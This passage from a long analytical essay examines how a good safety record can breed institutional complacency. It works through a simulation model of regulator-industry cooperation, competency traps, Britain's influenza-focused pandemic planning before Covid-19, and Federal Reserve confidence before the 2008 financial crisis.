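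cooperation = 0.5 × T / 0.8

The 0.5 is "normal cooperation", the level that the industry considers ordinary, and 0.8 is the trust that goes with it. Closer cooperation makes both sides content with less spare capacity, C, which includes things like preventive maintenance and wide tolerances that stop an incident from growing into a disaster:

target for C = 1 − cooperation

C reaches its target after a 24-month delay. If trust settles at 0.8, cooperation is 0.5 and the system drifts towards half of its full capacity. The regulator's mistake comes at the start of this loop, because F counts everyday breakdowns, which can become less common without a rare catastrophe becoming less likely.

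**Frozen standards.** The industry's safety standards, I, improve as engineers learn, but revisions take 12/F months. At the initial failure rate the delay is about 44 months. If F falls to 0.1, it is ten years. The standards also lose 1/120 of their value each month as equipment and uses change:

monthly change in I = (S − I) × F / 12 − I / 120

The first term can't go below zero.

**Drift.** The safety of the operator's daily work, O, follows the standards with a delay of 24 months, while the pursuit of productivity pulls it down. The gap between ideal and actual safety is G, and the likelihood of a disaster, L, follows that gap over 24 months:

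G = 1 − O × I

A disaster happens when L rises above C. The disaster sharply raises perceived risk and prompts a review of the standards, which makes the system safer for a while.

When G passes 0.72, a whistleblower inside the operator goes public. This has the same kind of effect as a disaster, but much smaller.

In the standard 120-month run, whistleblowing begins around month 52 and the disaster comes around month 63. The review of standards that follows dies out after roughly 30 months.

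In the model, a good record slows the operator's drift, which runs against the broader argument. The model treats the output lost to breakdowns as the reason to cut corners, so the pressure from productivity on the operator's safety equals F × O / 12 per month and weakens as failures become rare. A good record does harm instead by shrinking the spare capacity and freezing the standards.

### What the simulations found

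Supplement S1 also contains tests of what would happen if the constants were different.

| Change | Result within ten years |
|---|---|
| Each of the twelve most influential constants moved up or down by 10% (24 runs) | Disaster in all 24 runs |
| Normal cooperation cut from 0.5 to 0.4 | Disaster |
| Normal cooperation cut to 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 | No disaster |
| Whistleblowing threshold lowered from 0.72 in steps of 0.04 | Disaster comes later and is smaller |
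| Whistleblowing threshold lowered to 0.56 | No disaster |
| Effect of guidelines on industry standards raised by 50% or 75% | Disaster |
| Effect of guidelines on industry standards doubled | No disaster |

Cutting normal cooperation works because it protects spare capacity. With trust at 0.8, normal cooperation of 0.3 leaves a target capacity of 0.7, compared with 0.5 in the standard run.

Whistleblowers prevented the disaster only when they spoke up much earlier, and it took six rounds in ten years. Each round prompted a modest review, just enough to keep the operator's safety above the danger level, while trust stayed fairly high and spare capacity kept shrinking. These whistleblowers are unusually reliable because they speak only when the gap really is large. A real regulator also hears false alarms and has to decide which warnings to believe.

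Doubling the effect of the guidelines only just avoided a disaster. At month 120, spare capacity was 0.45 and the likelihood of disaster was 0.43, so a disaster might still have occurred in the next few years.

The last run in the supplement combines stronger standards, earlier whistleblowing and normal cooperation of 0.2, and no disaster occurs. But cutting normal cooperation to 0.2 prevented disaster by itself, so this run can't show that the other two measures helped.

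### How much the model proves

The model's constants were chosen to reproduce the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261. On 31 January 2000 the plane fell into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board, after the threads wore out in a mechanism that controlled its tail. According to BTW Media, the official investigators blamed poor lubrication. They listed longer intervals between lubrications and inspections, and the FAA's approval of those intervals, among the contributing factors. The model describes this kind of loss of spare capacity.

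One accident provides very few facts for setting 43 constants, even though a few are only software settings. According to Supplement S1, other values can produce very different behaviour, and some constants, including the whistleblowing threshold, were chosen specifically to match the history. The model therefore shows that the story is coherent, with each step following from the one before and ending in disaster, but not that real regulators often behave this way. The 24 runs, which changed only one constant at a time, show that the result does not depend on fine-tuning any single constant, but they can't show that the equations are right. Finding out how common the pattern is requires statistical studies of many organisations.

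The model also has no randomness. A disaster happens as soon as L exceeds C and never before, so the simulation leaves out the luck that makes clean records hard to interpret in the real world.

The advice about cooperation also rests on an assumption. Bhardwaj and Akkermans say they want to keep cooperation within a "Goldilocks range", neither too close nor too distant. But in the supplement's equations, cooperation only reduces spare capacity. It never helps the regulator learn about a problem sooner, so less of it is always better. The runs can therefore support a warning against too much cooperation, but they can't show the minimum a regulator needs.

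### Cooperation or capture?

Bhardwaj and Akkermans resist regulatory capture as the explanation for such disasters. Regulators have to rely on the companies they supervise, and in their account ordinary operational pressures make the relationship too close, even if nobody has a bad motive. An advantage of this account is that it can explain why a regulator relaxes in ways that bring the industry little benefit, like the Coast Guard's cuts to its radar staff at Valdez. It also explains why an agency might relax most with a company that has earned its trust.

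Someone who thinks regulators relax because industry has captured them could point to Alaska Airlines, the airline in the model. *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices* cites a newspaper story from March 1999, less than a year before the crash, headlined "FAA Inspectors: Alaska gets special treatment". A headline is weak evidence, but if the FAA was more lenient with Alaska than with other airlines that had equally good records, trust based on safety can't explain the difference.

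Either the confidence trap or regulatory capture could explain the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. INSEAD Knowledge's *Can we stop giants failing us* blames the confidence trap, because the FAA let Boeing design and certify the flight-control software at the centre of the crashes, and then modify it without oversight. Based on a later simulation, it adds that being too big to fail makes disasters in the trap larger and more frequent. Understanding Society's *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019) sees a "smoking gun" for capture. It quotes a former FAA lawyer, Doug Anderson, who said the law renewing the agency's powers "mandated regulatory capture". Congress passed that law in October 2018, after the FAA had approved the plane, so it can't have caused the approval. It is better evidence that the FAA depended on industry partly because Congress chose that arrangement, which an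 account based on everyday working relationships would miss.

The best argument for regulatory capture comes from the simulations. Lowering the constant for normal cooperation from 0.5 to 0.3 prevents disaster, but no equation explains why it starts at 0.5. Industry influence could be the reason. Bhardwaj and Akkermans also recommend limiting the "revolving door" of staff moving between regulators and companies, a standard remedy for capture, although the model doesn't represent staff changing jobs.

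Capture and trust may overlap. Freudenburg described pressures "far more subtle" than outright capture, which arise because regulators often have to choose an exact number to separate safe from unsafe. Industry can put a seemingly precise figure on the cost of a stricter limit, while the benefit is almost always open to debate. Industry can also pay scientists to look for errors that make a risk estimate too high, but citizens' groups can rarely pay anyone to look for errors that make it too low. This effectively pressures agencies not to regulate without unambiguous evidence of harm, and a clean record makes that evidence harder to find.

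## Why can skill at an old problem hide a new one?

Some institutions keep their staff, money and attention and still miss a new danger, because they are watching for an old one. In the summer of 2001, American intelligence agencies had a stream of reports about possible terrorist attacks inside the United States, some involving aircraft. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) recounts that most officials nevertheless expected an attack overseas, perhaps in Saudi Arabia or Israel. FBI agents investigating the bombing of an American warship in Yemen had orders to leave the country in case the attack came there. The officials were alert, but they had what Choo calls an epistemic blind spot, meaning that they disregarded warnings that did not fit what they already believed.

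Such beliefs can come from failure as easily as from success, and the attack on the warship was hardly a success. To blame past success, we need to explain how doing well at one task leads people away from another.

### The competency trap

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) explains this by describing organisations as bundles of routines, which people use more often when the results are good and less often when they are bad. People also get better at the routines they use, so a routine's results depend on how much practice staff have had as well as on how good it could become. In a competency trap, an organisation does well with an inferior method, so it keeps using that method and never gets enough practice with a superior one to make it worth using.

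Suppose an agency has used method A for years and scores 8 with it. Method B would score 5 the first time, then one point more with each use until it reached 12. An agency that chooses methods by their results will try B once, score 5 and go back to A.

To reach 12, the agency would have to accept worse results for its first three uses of B, which would score 5, 6 and 7. The fourth use would match its current results, and by the end of the seventh the agency would have made up its earlier losses. From the eighth use on, it would score four points higher each time.

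If the same agency had a poorer past and scored only 4 with A, its first try of B, which scores 5, would be an improvement, so it would carry on and eventually reach 12. It would start out half as good as the original agency but end up 50 per cent better, because only skill with A held the original agency back.

Not every organisation falls into this trap. Levitt and March note that organisations are unlikely to keep an old method if the new one is far better, and that learning a new method quickly makes the trap less likely. If B improved by four points with each use, a second try would score 9 and the agency would switch. Staying with A can also be the right choice. An agency that expects to face the problem only five more times would lose five points in total by changing to B.

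Agencies that guard against disasters have a harder time than this example suggests, because they may get no score for B. They can see how well A works in the small emergencies that happen every year, but if B is for an emergency that has not happened yet, they can see only its cost.

### What learning leaves out

In *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) treat the competency trap as part of a wider problem. They argue that learning from experience makes organisations short-sighted, so that they overlook the long run, the wider system and failures.

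Organisations overlook the long run because practising a familiar task improves results at once, while the loss of other abilities becomes apparent only when conditions change. Ford became so efficient at making the Model T that it had to close its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A. Maintaining broader knowledge would help, but an organisation can't easily tell which knowledge it will need, and by the time it can, it may be too late to acquire it.

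Each agency has a reason to let others experiment first, because whoever experiments bears the burden while everyone else can copy what works. If every agency waits, nobody experiments and the wider system suffers. Good work by junior staff can also hide a problem from their superiors. When inspectors find a way around an outdated rule, their superiors are under less pressure to rewrite it.

Skilled people have fewer failures, so they see fewer of them. Levinthal and March thought that experience probably makes nuclear safety engineers overconfident, since hardly any of them ever see a major accident. Promotion adds to the effect. If 100 equally able officials each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident during a posting, about 90 will have none. If the agency promotes only from those 90, none of its leaders will have lived through an incident, and their records will make the job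 look safer than it is.

These are arguments about how organisations behave, and neither paper measures how often safety agencies fall into these traps. Levinthal and March also describe an opposite trap, in which an organisation drops each new method before its staff have learned to use it. In the example above, an agency in this trap would try methods B, C and D once each and score 5 every time. So telling successful institutions to experiment more is not always good advice.

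### Why very safe systems learn less

Institutions that learn from accidents face a further difficulty, because fixing the cause of one kind of accident leaves them with fewer accidents to learn from. Suppose an industry has one common fault that causes ten accidents a year, and twenty rare faults that each cause one accident a century. Investigators soon find the common fault, and fixing it prevents 98 per cent of all accidents. The industry then has an accident about every five years, each with a different cause, and each investigation removes only a twentieth of the risk left after the common fault was fixed. Even if investigators fix every rare fault the first time it causes an accident, they will need about 67 years to find half of them.

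After the financial crisis, Malcolm Sparrow, a professor of public management at Harvard, wrote in an article for aviation safety specialists that "in mature regulatory environments, all catastrophic failures are novel" (*Lessons from the Financial 'Accident'*, 2009). American regulators had learned from the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among mortgage lenders in the 1980s, but they had learned how to prevent another savings and loan crisis. He thought that regulators in mature environments have to study the early events that might one day combine into a disaster, which takes imagination and is hard to organise or measure.

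The French safety researcher René Amalberti argued in 2001 that the safest industries stop improving at a risk of around one disaster in ten million operations. He did not expect more of the usual measures, such as rules and incident reports, to reduce that risk much further. Some researchers add that very safe industries become so bound by procedure that their staff lose the ability to improvise.

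Sparrow's "all" is too strong. The Exxon Valdez hit a charted reef, and NASA lost Columbia in much the same way as Challenger. Mature institutions can forget old lessons as well as run out of new ones to learn. But he is right that a record of solved problems is a poor guide to the unsolved ones, and an institution with few new lessons of its own depends heavily on learning from other people's disasters.

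### Britain prepares for influenza

In 2019 people in the UK and abroad widely believed that the country was among the best prepared for a pandemic. That year's Global Health Security Index, which compared countries' defences against disease, ranked it near the top. By June 2023 official figures put UK deaths involving Covid-19 at over 225,000. In *Module 1 report*, the first from the public inquiry she chairs, Hallett (2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

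The government had prepared for influenza with good reason. Influenza had caused every respiratory pandemic since 1918, and Hallett accepts that it was the biggest predictable threat from any pathogen. But the government's only pandemic strategy, which the Department of Health published in 2011 and never updated, covered influenza alone. Officials thought they could adapt it to other diseases, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

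UK planners prepared for a virus that would make half the population ill and kill 2.5 per cent of those who fell ill, or up to 837,500 people at the UK's 2020 population. They also assumed that nobody could stop such a virus from spreading through the country. Their plan was therefore mostly about coping with the sick and the dead, and it left out suppression, which means restricting contact between people so severely that an epidemic shrinks.

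A separate programme dealt with rare and deadly infections such as Ebola and MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Its staff tried to stop these diseases from spreading by tracing each patient's contacts and isolating people, but they worked with small numbers. The four treatment centres for airborne infections had two beds each, and Public Health England, the agency responsible for testing and tracing, called outbreaks of a few hundred cases "large scale".

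Covid-19 fell into a gap between the two programmes. It spread as widely as influenza, but the most promising early measures were those officials used against Ebola and MERS. The government's 2019 risk assessment included a new infectious disease, but on the assumption that basic contact tracing would control it. Hallett says nobody gave her an adequate explanation for the gap.

The UK's experience before 2020 gave officials little reason to look for it.

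| Outbreak | What happened in the UK | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–03 | One confirmed infection, no further spread | A 2003 exercise and a 2005 report pointed to the need for contact tracing, quarantine and spare capacity |
| Swine flu, 2009–10 | 457 recorded deaths, and less impact than a typical influenza season | An official review praised the response but warned that a worse virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner |
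| Ebola, 2013–16 | Three cases, no further spread | The government set up the programme for rare and deadly infections |
| MERS, from 2012 | Five cases | A 2016 exercise produced twelve actions, which the Department of Health assigned to nobody |

Swine flu was the only one of these outbreaks in which the influenza plans were used nationally. Levitt and March call it "superstitious learning" when people feel sure they have learned what works but have the causes wrong. This is likely in very good times, when only an exceptionally bad routine would fail. The 2009 virus was so mild that almost any plan would have looked adequate. Hallett concludes that the outbreak "to some extent" gave the British governments a false sense of security.

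### The exercises

Officials did not neglect the subject. They ran pandemic exercises from 2003 to 2018, and two in 2016 came close to exposing the gap.

Exercise Alice, in February 2016, simulated a MERS outbreak that began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before, and discussed isolating people in hotels. Their twelve actions included a plan for expanding testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never completed the briefing paper or the planning for quarantine.

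Exercise Cygnus followed in October. Over three days, more than 950 people from government, the health service and other bodies responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic that would kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The organisers set it in the seventh week of the pandemic, so nobody could practise stopping the virus early. They found that participants relied on memories of 2009 instead of turning to the plans, and concluded that the country's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

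No exercise in any of the UK's four nations tested the response to a new disease on the scale of a pandemic, so officials never practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Hallett also found that nobody at the Department of Health or Public Health England had compared the two 2016 exercises and asked how to slow a new virus that spread as widely as influenza.

Exercises can correct a competency trap by giving people practice with a method before they need it, but these exercises mostly gave officials more practice with the problems they already had in mind.

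### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS from the Middle East to South Korea, where it spread through hospitals and clinics. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards the country added beds for isolating patients, rooms with ventilators and dialysis, and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. When Covid-19 arrived in January 2020, South Korea soon found and isolated infected people. Taiwan did much the same after SARS.

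South Korea and the UK allow something close to the comparison that nobody can make for Valdez. South Korea had a moderate disaster with MERS and changed its system, while the UK had five cases and did not change its own. In terms of the earlier example, the outbreak lowered South Korea's score with its old method enough to make a new method worth learning.

The comparison is not a clean test, however, because Hallett chose South Korea and Taiwan for their success in 2020, and they differ from the UK in many ways besides their history of outbreaks. A fairer test would include every country with a serious coronavirus outbreak before 2020, such as Saudi Arabia, where scientists first identified MERS. British officials also knew about South Korea's outbreak, although the UK had not had one. The Department of Health had started studying how East Asian countries used quarantine, then put the work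 on hold in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise". Sir Christopher Wormald, the department's senior civil servant, told the inquiry that the work had not resumed by 2020.

### Success, money or leadership?

That decision suggests a different explanation, that the department was short of money and staff. Hallett found that public services, especially health and social care, had been running close to or beyond capacity even in normal times. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, warned that "notable resource pressures" in the Department of Health were the main risk to the work that followed Cygnus. Hallett does not attribute these pressures to a good record on pandemics.

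A lack of money can explain why officials left work unfinished and why Public Health England did not build more laboratories. It explains the narrow strategy less well, because a plan for two kinds of virus costs little more to write than a plan for one. Professor Dame Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including other diseases in the strategy. Public Health England also thought it was unlikely to use private laboratories to expand testing, although that would have been cheaper than keeping spare laboratories of its own.

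Hallett criticises leadership more severely. The ministerial committee that oversaw emergency preparations last met in February 2017, and the government abolished it in July 2019. The board that was supposed to act on the lessons of Cygnus did not meet for a year from November 2018. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. Hallett also says that advisers were not free enough to disagree and that ministers did not challenge them enough.

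But the strategy was already flawed when the committee was active. When ministers met after Cygnus, they asked for work on more radical ways to control the spread of influenza, but officials left it out of the board's plan. Poor leadership helps explain why nobody corrected the strategy between 2017 and 2020, but not why it was so narrow in 2011.

Success with influenza does not fully explain that either. The Department of Health set up its influenza programme in 2007, two years before the mild swine flu pandemic, so swine flu can't have caused the original choice. That choice came from a century of influenza pandemics, most of them deadly. At most, swine flu may have made officials less likely to reconsider it. It is also unclear whether the UK was good at handling influenza, since Cygnus showed that it was not ready for a severe outbreak.

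The competency trap better describes the programme for rare and deadly infections. Its staff were skilled at finding and isolating a handful of patients, and Hallett counts its creation among the UK's "notable successes". Its methods worked so well on small outbreaks that nobody had to find out whether they would work on large ones. In 2020 the government had to build mass testing and tracing from scratch.

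Hindsight affects this case too, because Hallett began her work after the pandemic. Two of her expert witnesses, Professor Jimmy Whitworth and Dr Charlotte Hammer, said the UK could not reasonably have been expected to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown virus, and she agreed. But she rejected the claim that nobody could have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic, and some of her evidence is much older than Covid-19. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, called for more local laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. He warned against assuming that SARS would not return or that another outbreak could be controlled. The 2005 report recorded that countries with large SARS outbreaks had controlled them with contact tracing and quarantine, without a vaccine, an effective treatment or a rapid test.

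Wormald told the inquiry that his department had been "overreliant on plans, period" and now put more weight on flexible capabilities that it could combine to suit each disease. Such capabilities are one answer to the problem Levinthal and March describe, that an organisation does not know which knowledge it will need. A laboratory network like South Korea's can test for many viruses, whereas a plan for influenza is useful mainly against influenza. But most of this flexible capacity would stand idle between pandemics, so a government would have to pay for it through years when it seemed to produce nothing.

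## Did financial regulators before 2008 rely too much on their record?

Unlike British officials before 2020, who had never had to manage a severe pandemic, American financial regulators before 2008 had been through several crises in twenty years and had come out of them well. They explained why in long speeches before the crash, so we can read what they inferred from their record without the distortion of hindsight.

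### Twenty good years

In August 1987, Alan Greenspan became chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank and one of the country's main bank regulators. The stock market crashed two months later. By the time he retired in January 2006, the Fed had dealt with three large financial shocks.

| Shock | What the Fed did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 1987: share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day | Promised cash to the banking system and lowered short-term interest rates | The economy kept growing until 1990 |
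| Autumn 1998: Russia defaulted on its debts, and Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed | Cut its main interest rate by 0.75 percentage points in three steps, and brought together LTCM's creditors, who rescued it with about $3.6 billion | Markets recovered and the economy kept growing |
| 2000–02: technology shares collapsed, terrorists attacked New York and Washington, and accounting scandals broke | Cut interest rates repeatedly, and lent banks more than $45 billion just after the attacks | A mild recession, in which the big banks stayed sound |

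LTCM was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund that invests for institutions and rich people, often with borrowed money.

Economists call the calm period that began in the mid-1980s the Great Moderation. Fed vice chairman Ferguson (2006) wrote in *Thoughts on Financial Stability and Central Banking* that growth in national output had been only about half as volatile since 1985 as in the previous 25 years. He listed four leading explanations. Three credited business, finance or the Fed: better control of inventories, financial innovations that kept credit available in downturns, and better monetary policy. The fourth was milder shocks, which he found less convincing than he once might have, because the economy had recently come through the Asian financial crisis, the 2001 attacks and a surge in oil prices.

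The Fed's loans and rate cuts probably prevented some harm, so part of this record was a real success. But three shocks without a disaster are weak evidence of safety, because by the same calculation as for the tankers, they rule out only a risk above 63 per cent per shock.

### Derivatives and securitised mortgages

A *derivative* is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. In a *credit default swap*, one side pays a regular fee and the other promises to cover the loss if a particular borrower fails to repay. A bank that has lent too much to one company can buy this protection and keep the customer. Greenspan told a banking conference in May 2005 that the debt covered by such credit derivatives had grown sixfold from 2001 to 2004, to $4.5 trillion (*Risk Transfer and Financial Stability*, 2005).

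*Securitisation* turns loans into investments. A bank makes thousands of mortgages, pools them and sells investors claims on the repayments. It usually divides the claims into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest loses money only after all the others have been wiped out. A *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO) applies the same slicing to other debts, including tranches of mortgage pools. Greenspan said that a dollar in a CDO's lowest tranche could carry thirty or forty times the risk of a dollar in its highest.

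The safety of the highest tranche depends on whether borrowers default at the same time. Imagine a pool of 100 equal loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, where lenders recover nothing from loans that default. The lower tranches absorb the first 15 defaults. If the loans default independently, the chance of a sixteenth default is about 1 in 27,000.

Now suppose that nine times in ten house prices hold up across the country and each loan has a 3 per cent chance of default, but one time in ten they fall and the chance rises to 23 per cent. Each loan still has a 5 per cent chance of default overall, but the top tranche now loses money nearly one time in ten.

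The risk of loss on mortgage securities is hard to see in good years. An analyst who had data only from times when house prices held up would estimate a default rate of 3 per cent. If the analyst also assumed that loans default independently, the top tranche would seem to have a 1 in 19 million chance of a loss.

### What Greenspan inferred

In the May 2005 speech, Greenspan called derivatives and better risk measurement "key factors underpinning the greater resilience of our largest financial institutions". He cited the credit cycle of 2001–02, when many companies defaulted but the largest banks coped. He had made much the same argument at the same conference two years earlier.

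Alan Greenspan gave more warnings than his later reputation suggests. He worried that a handful of dealers dominated some derivatives markets, and that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, had borrowed too much to fund their vast mortgage portfolios. He passed on advice that investors in CDOs should not rely only on credit ratings, and a warning that even experts found it hard to estimate how likely borrowers were to default together. Some of the new products had not been through a bad market. He said risk models drew on the past behaviour of markets, "which is not an infallible guide to the future".

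In his next sentence, he said the history of these products "encourages confidence" that markets would successfully adopt many of the newer ones. He relied on that record even though he had seen that it came from good conditions.

Greenspan also had an argument that did not depend on the recent calm. A bank that lends to a hedge fund risks its own money, so it has reason to check what the fund is doing. He thought this "private regulation" restrained risk far better than government did, except where government guarantees made lenders careless. He feared that people who trusted regulators too much would stop checking for themselves.

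But Greenspan's own speech contained a counterexample. He said LTCM had grown so large because the banks that dealt with it were "perhaps awed" by its managers' reputations and failed to control the risk. Those banks tightened their checks after 1998, but by 2005 the Fed had noticed that competition was loosening some of them again. Greenspan thus saw Freudenburg's atrophy of vigilance in the banks. To address it, he encouraged the banks and their supervisors to be more alert, and he opposed setting capital requirements for hedge funds.

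### The exchange at Jackson Hole

In August 2005, the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual conference for central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, reviewed Greenspan's career. Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), had been asked to speak on how finance had changed. In his speech, he asked whether the changes had made the world riskier (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*).

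He started with how bankers and investment managers were paid. Bankers in the 1950s and 1960s were cautious because they earned mostly fixed salaries, faced little competition, and could lose their depositors if they made a serious mistake. The investment managers who now handled much of people's savings gained a lot from a good year, lost less from a bad one, and had to beat their rivals.

Such a manager can do well by taking risks that investors can't see. Rajan's example was selling guarantees against default. Suppose a fund collects $1.5 million a year for insuring $100 million of debt, which has a 1 in 50 chance each year of becoming worthless. The guarantee costs the fund $2 million a year on average, more than it collects. But the fund has a 90 per cent chance of getting through five years without paying out, during which the manager will seem to be earning a steady return at no risk.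 Dangers like this are called *tail risks*, because they lie at the far end of the range of possible outcomes.

Managers also have a reason to copy each other, since investors are less likely to sack a manager who lost money when everybody else did. Rajan said that copying and hiding risk reinforce each other in a boom, as many managers take the same hidden risk that prices will suddenly fall.

In 1998 the banks had steadied the system by taking in money from nervous investors and lending it to companies that could no longer borrow in the markets. Rajan doubted that banks could do this again. They were selling their simple loans and taking on complicated risks, which they could manage only while others were willing to trade. His measures of bank earnings and of how close banks were to default suggested they were no safer than before, even though they held more *capital*, the owners' money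 that absorbs losses.

"The absence of volatility does not imply the absence of risk," Rajan said. He granted that the system had survived the shocks of 1987, 1998 and 2000–01, with skilful help from the Fed, and noted that there had been only two recessions under Greenspan, both mild. But he asked whether the shocks had been large enough, and in the right places, to test the system fully, since a fall in share prices might do less damage than a shock to credit.

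He thought the chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" had perhaps risen but was still small. He described markets as extremely healthy, but added that excesses tend to build up at such times. He made modest proposals, suggesting that supervisors might look beyond banks to hedge funds and that top investment managers might have to keep, say, 10 per cent of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

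Donald Kohn, a member of the Fed's governing board, gave one of the two prepared responses at the *Jackson Hole Conference* and defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine" (Kohn, 2005). It holds that new financial technology generally makes the system stronger, that private parties are usually good at protecting themselves, and that government should regulate only where it can clearly do better.

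Kohn pointed out that individual investors can take more risk without making the whole system more fragile. He argued that if Rajan were right about the system, there should be some sign of it, but the evidence suggested the opposite. Output and inflation in rich countries had become much steadier. Asset prices had not become more volatile over 25 years, though he would have expected them to if managers were copying each other more. Lenders kept credit flowing in 2001–03 even though share prices fell sharply and defaults rose, which he called "surely tail events by most definitions". Japan, which had kept the old bank-based model, had suffered more trouble from its financial system than any other rich country.

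The comparison with Japan was a good one, and it did not depend on America's luck. But the tail events of 2001–03 were mainly falls in share prices and corporate defaults. They tested banks' corporate lending but could not show how the system would cope with a fall in house prices, and Rajan had named housing as a concern. Kohn also cited traders' expectations of low volatility as evidence against Rajan, but traders used to calm would expect more of it whether or not they were right.

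He acknowledged the danger of complacency, saying that people "may well perceive the economy as more stable than it is" or overrate the Fed's power to steady it. He thought reminders of uncertainty were the right response, and he opposed rules on pay, which he expected firms to evade.

Much of the audience sided with Kohn. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise "largely misguided", while Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, defended Rajan. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009), Rajan attributed the reception partly to a feeling that he was spoiling a farewell party, but more to a belief that the private sector could look after itself and that the Fed could clean up if it didn't. He said the successes of 1998 and 2001 had led to a feeling that "the Fed can take care of it".

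Rajan had been proved right by then, which might have coloured his memory, but Kohn's text from 2005 supports him because it relies on the same episodes. Kohn even suggested that market crises might be easier to cushion than banking crises, because the Fed could cut interest rates and supply cash. Rajan answered in 2009 that banks had kept working through the earlier troubles, so rate cuts reached borrowers. Once mortgage losses had damaged the banks themselves, cutting rates did much less.

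### Doubts inside the Fed

Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of Wall Street's largest banks, gave three speeches in 2006 that came close to Rajan's argument. In the February speech, *Risk Management Challenges in the U.S. Financial System* (2006), he said that the system's resilience to past shocks "owes something to the nature of those shocks" and to the Fed's ability to soften them. He added that credit derivatives had developed during a period of low losses and steady growth, so even the best tools for measuring potential losses were less useful than they would be after the market had been through some adversity.

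In *Implications of Growth in Credit Derivatives for Financial Stability* (May 2006), Geithner explained that long periods of low losses and low volatility hold down estimates of risk. Lenders then accept less protection, and a bad year brings larger surprises. He also thought the crises of the previous 25 years had become a weaker guide, partly because the system had learned to cope with them. Similar crises would probably do less damage, he said, "but most crises come from the unanticipated".

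By September 2006, Geithner was both defending the record and doubting it in the same speech, *Hedge Funds and Derivatives and Their Implications for the Financial System*. He said the financial system's resilience was "not just good luck", and his evidence did not depend on the lack of disasters. American banks' main measure of capital had risen from about 6.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets in the early 1990s to about 8.5 per cent. But he also warned that nobody could assume the standards that had worked in the recent past would work in future, because nobody knew how far the good economy had helped the banks and how far the banks had helped the economy. He said the recent stability "probably understates potential risk".

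Ferguson was more optimistic, though he too warned against looking only backward. He noted that many new instruments depended on finding a buyer quickly, which would probably be impossible in a crisis. He hoped firms had plans for that.

Both men still judged that the changes had made the system safer on balance. Geithner did act on his doubts. In September 2005 the New York Fed had called in the 14 main dealers in credit derivatives, whose paperwork was so far behind that firms often did not know who was on the other side of their contracts. The dealers cleared much of the backlog within months. This was useful, but regulators and dealers already knew how to fix that sort of problem. Geithner urged firms to hold enough capital for harder times, but the Fed did not force them to prepare for losses as large as those that came.

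Some senior officials saw the flaw in inferring safety from a calm record, but it made little difference. An institution can contain people who doubt its record and still act as if the record were sound, particularly if acting on those doubts would mean making profitable banks earn less.

### What was new in 2007 and 2008

American house prices began to fall in 2006, and borrowers with poor credit stopped paying their mortgages. In June 2007, two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns failed because of their mortgage investments. Bear Stearns itself collapsed in March 2008. That September, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and the government rescued the insurer AIG, which had sold guarantees on mortgage securities. Rajan later said that insurers had sold credit default swaps as though they would never have to pay.

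Part of the danger lay outside ordinary banks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress set up in 2009, described a *shadow banking system* that had grown to rival the traditional one. Its investment banks, funds and off-balance-sheet companies did much of what banks do without the same supervision or protection. Greenspan had welcomed the movement of risk to such firms because he thought the market disciplined them better than regulators disciplined banks.

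These firms also relied on very short loans. In the *repo* market, a firm sells securities and promises to buy them back soon, often the next day, for slightly more. This is in effect an overnight loan with the securities as collateral. Firms used these loans to fund investments that would take years to pay off, so they had to borrow again every morning. Once lenders doubted that mortgage securities were worth what the firms claimed, they could stop lending. Deposit insurance had largely ended such runs on ordinary banks since the 1930s, but nobody insured overnight loans to investment banks. If a firm had one dollar of capital for every thirty dollars of assets, a fall of little more than 3 per cent in the value of those assets would wipe out its capital, and having to sell in a hurry could cause such a fall.

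Mortgage losses also came at the same time, as house prices fell across the whole country. In the worked example above, this is the one time in ten when 23 per cent of borrowers default. Officials believed that securitisation had spread the risk, but the commission found that the risk had become concentrated, with banks keeping many of the supposedly safest tranches.

The 2008 crisis was only partly a novel risk. Runs are among the oldest dangers in finance, and house prices had fallen nationally in the Great Depression. The 2008 run was new in that it hit firms outside the old protections and was set off by losses on instruments that had never been through a housing slump. The officials' data came from other firms and from decades without a national fall in house prices, which made it easy to think that modern finance had overcome a familiar danger.

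### What the inquiries concluded

The commission's majority concluded that the crisis could have been avoided. It said officials had ignored or played down warning signs, including an explosion in risky mortgages and a steep rise in household debt. It blamed much of the crisis on a widespread faith that markets would correct themselves and financial firms could police themselves. It also rejected the view that regulators had lacked the power to act. Only the Fed could have set sensible standards for mortgage lending, and it had not done so.

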